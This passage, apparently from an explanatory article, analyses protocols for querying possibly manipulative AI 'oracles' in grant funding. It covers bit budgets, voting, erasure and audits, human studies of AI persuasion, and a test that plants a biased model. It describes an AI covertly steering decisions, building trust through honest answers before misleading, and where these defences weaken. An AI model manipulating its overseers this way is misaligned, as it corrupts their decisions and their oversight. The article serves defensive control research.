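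That question is easier to score but less useful. Suppose the projects' quality follows a bell curve and the models estimate it without error. Choosing the group with the highest average in every round would then select a project about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, which would rank around 24th of the 1,024. The best project would be about 3.2 above. More than half of the gain comes in the last round, where the groups are single projects. Grouping similar projects would make the averages more informative, but it would also let a model that favours field A steer the choice towards a whole group of that field's projects.

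Until the assessors finish, nobody may ask any oracle about these projects. An erasure in round 5 costs only money, because the four projects that receive support are the last four candidates. After an erasure in round 1, the four projects are picked at random from the full list, so the oracles have contributed nothing.

The protocol also needs an audit of completed runs. After each one, the funder supports a second project drawn at random from the original list, and assessors who don't know which is which compare the two a year later. With the audit and the erasures, the funder pays for an average of 2.8 grants per run instead of one. A funder who can't afford this could use small pilot grants or cut the erasure rate to 1%. At that rate, people would read all five results 95% of the time, but the models would rarely receive a score.

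### Which measures help and which hinder

Erasure suits a series of rounds because each round's reward is final before the next one starts. Without erasure, the rewards in all five rounds would depend on the same later outcome, whether the funded project succeeds.

Other combinations need an extra rule:

| Combination | Effect | Rule for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Voting and the bit budget | Helps: the result of a vote uses no more bits than one model's answer with a refusal | Print only the result |
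| Voting and shuffling | Helps: the models' position biases no longer add up | Give each model a different order |
| Erasure and successive rounds | Helps: rewards are final before the next round | End the run after an erasure |
| Paraphrases and the bit budget | Hinders: nine separate answers carry 18 bits a round | Have a program combine the answers before anyone reads them |
| Several models and erasure | Hinders: with separate 10% draws, people read at least one other model's answer after 99% of erasures | Use one draw for all models |
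| Asking again and erasure | Hinders: people read a replacement for the erased answer | Finish all repeats and consistency checks before the draw |
| Audits and erasure | Hinders if a good audit benefits the model, because read answers then affect its reward | Keep audit results out of training and out of the choice of models |

The last rule is awkward because a funder would want to replace a model that did badly in audits. Doing so repeatedly would recreate the outer loop from the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Replacing models based only on erased rounds avoids this, but at this rate ten runs produce only about four such rounds.

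The defences also differ in what they assume, what they cost and how well they hold up over a long series:

| Defence | Motive, capacity or detection? | What must be true of the oracle? | Cost in useful answers | Over many questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit budget | Limits capacity | It has no uncounted channel | Rules out free text and most questions | Each extra bit doubles the bound |
| Rewording and randomizing | Limits the capacity to coordinate | Its plan depends on wording, position or particular questions | Restricts follow-up questions | A preference for certain content keeps adding up |
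| Several models | Limits one model's capacity | It differs from the other models in its errors and aims | Leaves some questions without a majority | A shared lean keeps adding up |
| Cross-checks | Detect attempts | Its manipulation leaves something a checker can recognise | Delays answers and needs measurements | Repeated manipulation becomes easier to catch, but a single bad answer does not |
| Erasure | Removes the motive | It pursues only its own episode's reward | Loses the erased answers | Related questions and other oracles weaken it |

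### What repeated advice does to people

All these defences rest on the assumption that a series of answers can influence people, and experiments have begun to measure how much. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder. Fifty participants judged 53% of the sets to be sad, and a neural network trained on their answers classified 65% of new sets as sad.

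Another 50 participants worked with the network for 300 trials, giving their own answer each time before seeing the network's. They called 50.7% of the sets sad in the first of six blocks and 61.4% in the last. Participants who saw other people's answers showed no such rise. Part of the difference came from the network's stronger bias and part from its being labelled an AI. When the researchers presented the network as a human partner, the figure rose only to 55.3%.

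In a similar task with moving dots, an algorithm overstated the share moving right by about 25 percentage points. Over five blocks, people who worked with it came to overstate the share by 5 points on average, and their error grew by about a point per block. In another version, participants thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal. The accurate algorithm also improved their own judgement. These were short perceptual tasks, and Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the bias lasted.

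Knowing how earlier advice turned out protects people from an adviser that is always wrong, but it can make a previously reliable one more dangerous. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five reasoning questions with a language model that had been either right or wrong on the first four. On the fifth question, the model always argued against a correct answer that the student had given with about 95% confidence. The table gives the share of students who switched to the wrong answer:

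| | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see it | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. The top row suggests that an oracle could use four honest answers to make a fifth, dishonest one more persuasive. Across all conditions, conversations persuaded 42% of students, while a single line naming an answer persuaded 17%. This gives some support to fixed answer lists, apart from their effect on how many bits the oracle can send.

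Evidence over weeks or months is thinner, and the effects seem smaller. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people. The gap between people's willingness to ask AI for advice and their willingness to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, among users of a flattering AI than among users of a neutral one. This difference appeared early and persisted. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found changed moral judgements after about two weeks, but in only 47 people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people 5 to 10 months after a conversation and found that 14% of the AI's original effect on attitudes remained. Such fading is less reassuring for a funder, because a grant stays awarded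 after the opinion behind it has changed back.

Advice can also leave decisions unchanged or improve them. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested 1,500 people on 30 kinds of decision and found that AI advice on average moved them away from their initial leanings. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Participants rated AI advisers as far more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, differences small enough to be due to chance. The AI had no instructions to push people either way, so the result is weak evidence about a hostile adviser, but it does show that trust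 ratings are a poor substitute for measuring decisions.

### Testing with a biased adviser

There appears to be no published test of a complete query protocol. Armstrong and O'Rourke's only experiment is the simulation with 26 fictional companies, and the experiments on advice described above test how people react without the defences.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by testing one safeguard. In the study, 488 people sought advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. Participants who saw warnings naming the model's manipulative tactics during the conversation moved 78% less towards that objective in their beliefs. An operator could make the same comparison for a whole protocol by planting a biased model among the three.

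Suppose the testers instruct one model to steer grants towards field A without making its aim obvious. They then recruit people to act as funders and assign them at random to these conditions:

- no AI advice;
- the biased model alone, with no defences;
- the full protocol with three honest models;
- the full protocol with one biased model;
- the same protocol without the bit budget, without shuffling, without voting or without audits, each as a separate condition.

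The main measure is the share of final grants that go to field A, compared with the share when all the models are honest. For example, the last round might have two equally good projects from each field. If the two honest models choose at random and the funder accepts the result, the biased model raises field A's chance from 50% to 69%. Acting alone, it could raise that chance to 100%. Because the four projects are equally good, none of its choices counts as an error, so a test that measured only errors per answer would miss the bias.

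Detecting a shift from 50% to 69% with 80% power takes about 100 final decisions per condition, or 800 in all. Detecting a 10-point shift would take about 390 per condition, and a 5-point shift nearly 1,600. Five rounds that lead to one grant count as one decision.

The testers should also ask participants to make some choices without advice before and after the series, as in the experiment with faces. If the oracle's bias has spread to these choices, switching the oracle off would not remove it. If committees make the real decisions, the test should use committees, because people also influence one another. In a simulation of a social network, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that the long-run shift in average opinion could reach 8.9 times the AI's average one-off bias.

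The test has to run the protocol as people will use it, including the rounds without a majority. Testing the models separately would not be enough, because a model may answer a direct question differently from how it advises people in conversation. When Maier and colleagues asked their model directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) has a suitable design for testing the rounds without a majority. An AI withholds advice on some of six tasks, and the researchers then measure how readily people accept its advice on two more. Seeing "no majority" now and then might make people more cautious, or make them trust the majorities too much.

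The tests should also cover more than one kind of bias. In a second test, the planted model could answer honestly for four rounds and mislead only in the fifth. A third test could give all three models the same bias, which the vote should fail to stop.

To test whether erasure removes the incentive for manipulation, the testers would have to train two copies of a model, one scored on answers that people read and the other only on erased answers, and see whether the first learns to steer its readers. Planting a bias can't test this, because a model instructed to favour field A will do so whatever its reward. The test with two copies would be a version of the 26-company simulation with real people in place of the formula.

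A test that lasts for weeks also has to allow for dropouts. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected four weekly AI conversations from each participant, but only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered completed everything and passed the quality checks. If people who distrust the adviser leave first, the adviser will look more persuasive than it is.

### Signs of failure in use

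A protocol that passes such a test can still deteriorate once staff rely on it. An operator can watch for most of the signs in ordinary records:

- The budget grows. One extension may have a good reason, but repeated extensions mean that the limit no longer limits anything. Each extra round with five outcomes multiplies the bound by five, so a sixth round would raise it from 0.3% to 1.6%.

- Earlier answers suggest the next questions. Staff can compare each question with the list they wrote before the first round and record where any new one came from. If most new questions originate in the oracle's answers, the oracle is helping to set the agenda.

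- Agreement rises while checking does not. Staff can write down their own choice before reading each result, and the operator can track how often the two match. More matches could mean that staff are learning from a good adviser or that they are absorbing its bias, and only outside checks can tell these apart. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice made people more confident while the share of correct answers fell by about 18 percentage points.

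- Staff hand over more and verify less. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) counts changes in delegation and verification among the gradual effects of repeated AI use. Late audits and unread audit reports are early evidence of both.

- People look for a way round erasures. Even a question to a public chatbot about the same projects can spoil the score, so the operator should void the score of any erased round in which this happens.

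- "No majority" becomes rare. If the models used to disagree in one round in ten and now almost never do, the questions may have become easier, or updates may have made the models more alike. Repeating the test of how often they make the same mistakes would help to show which.
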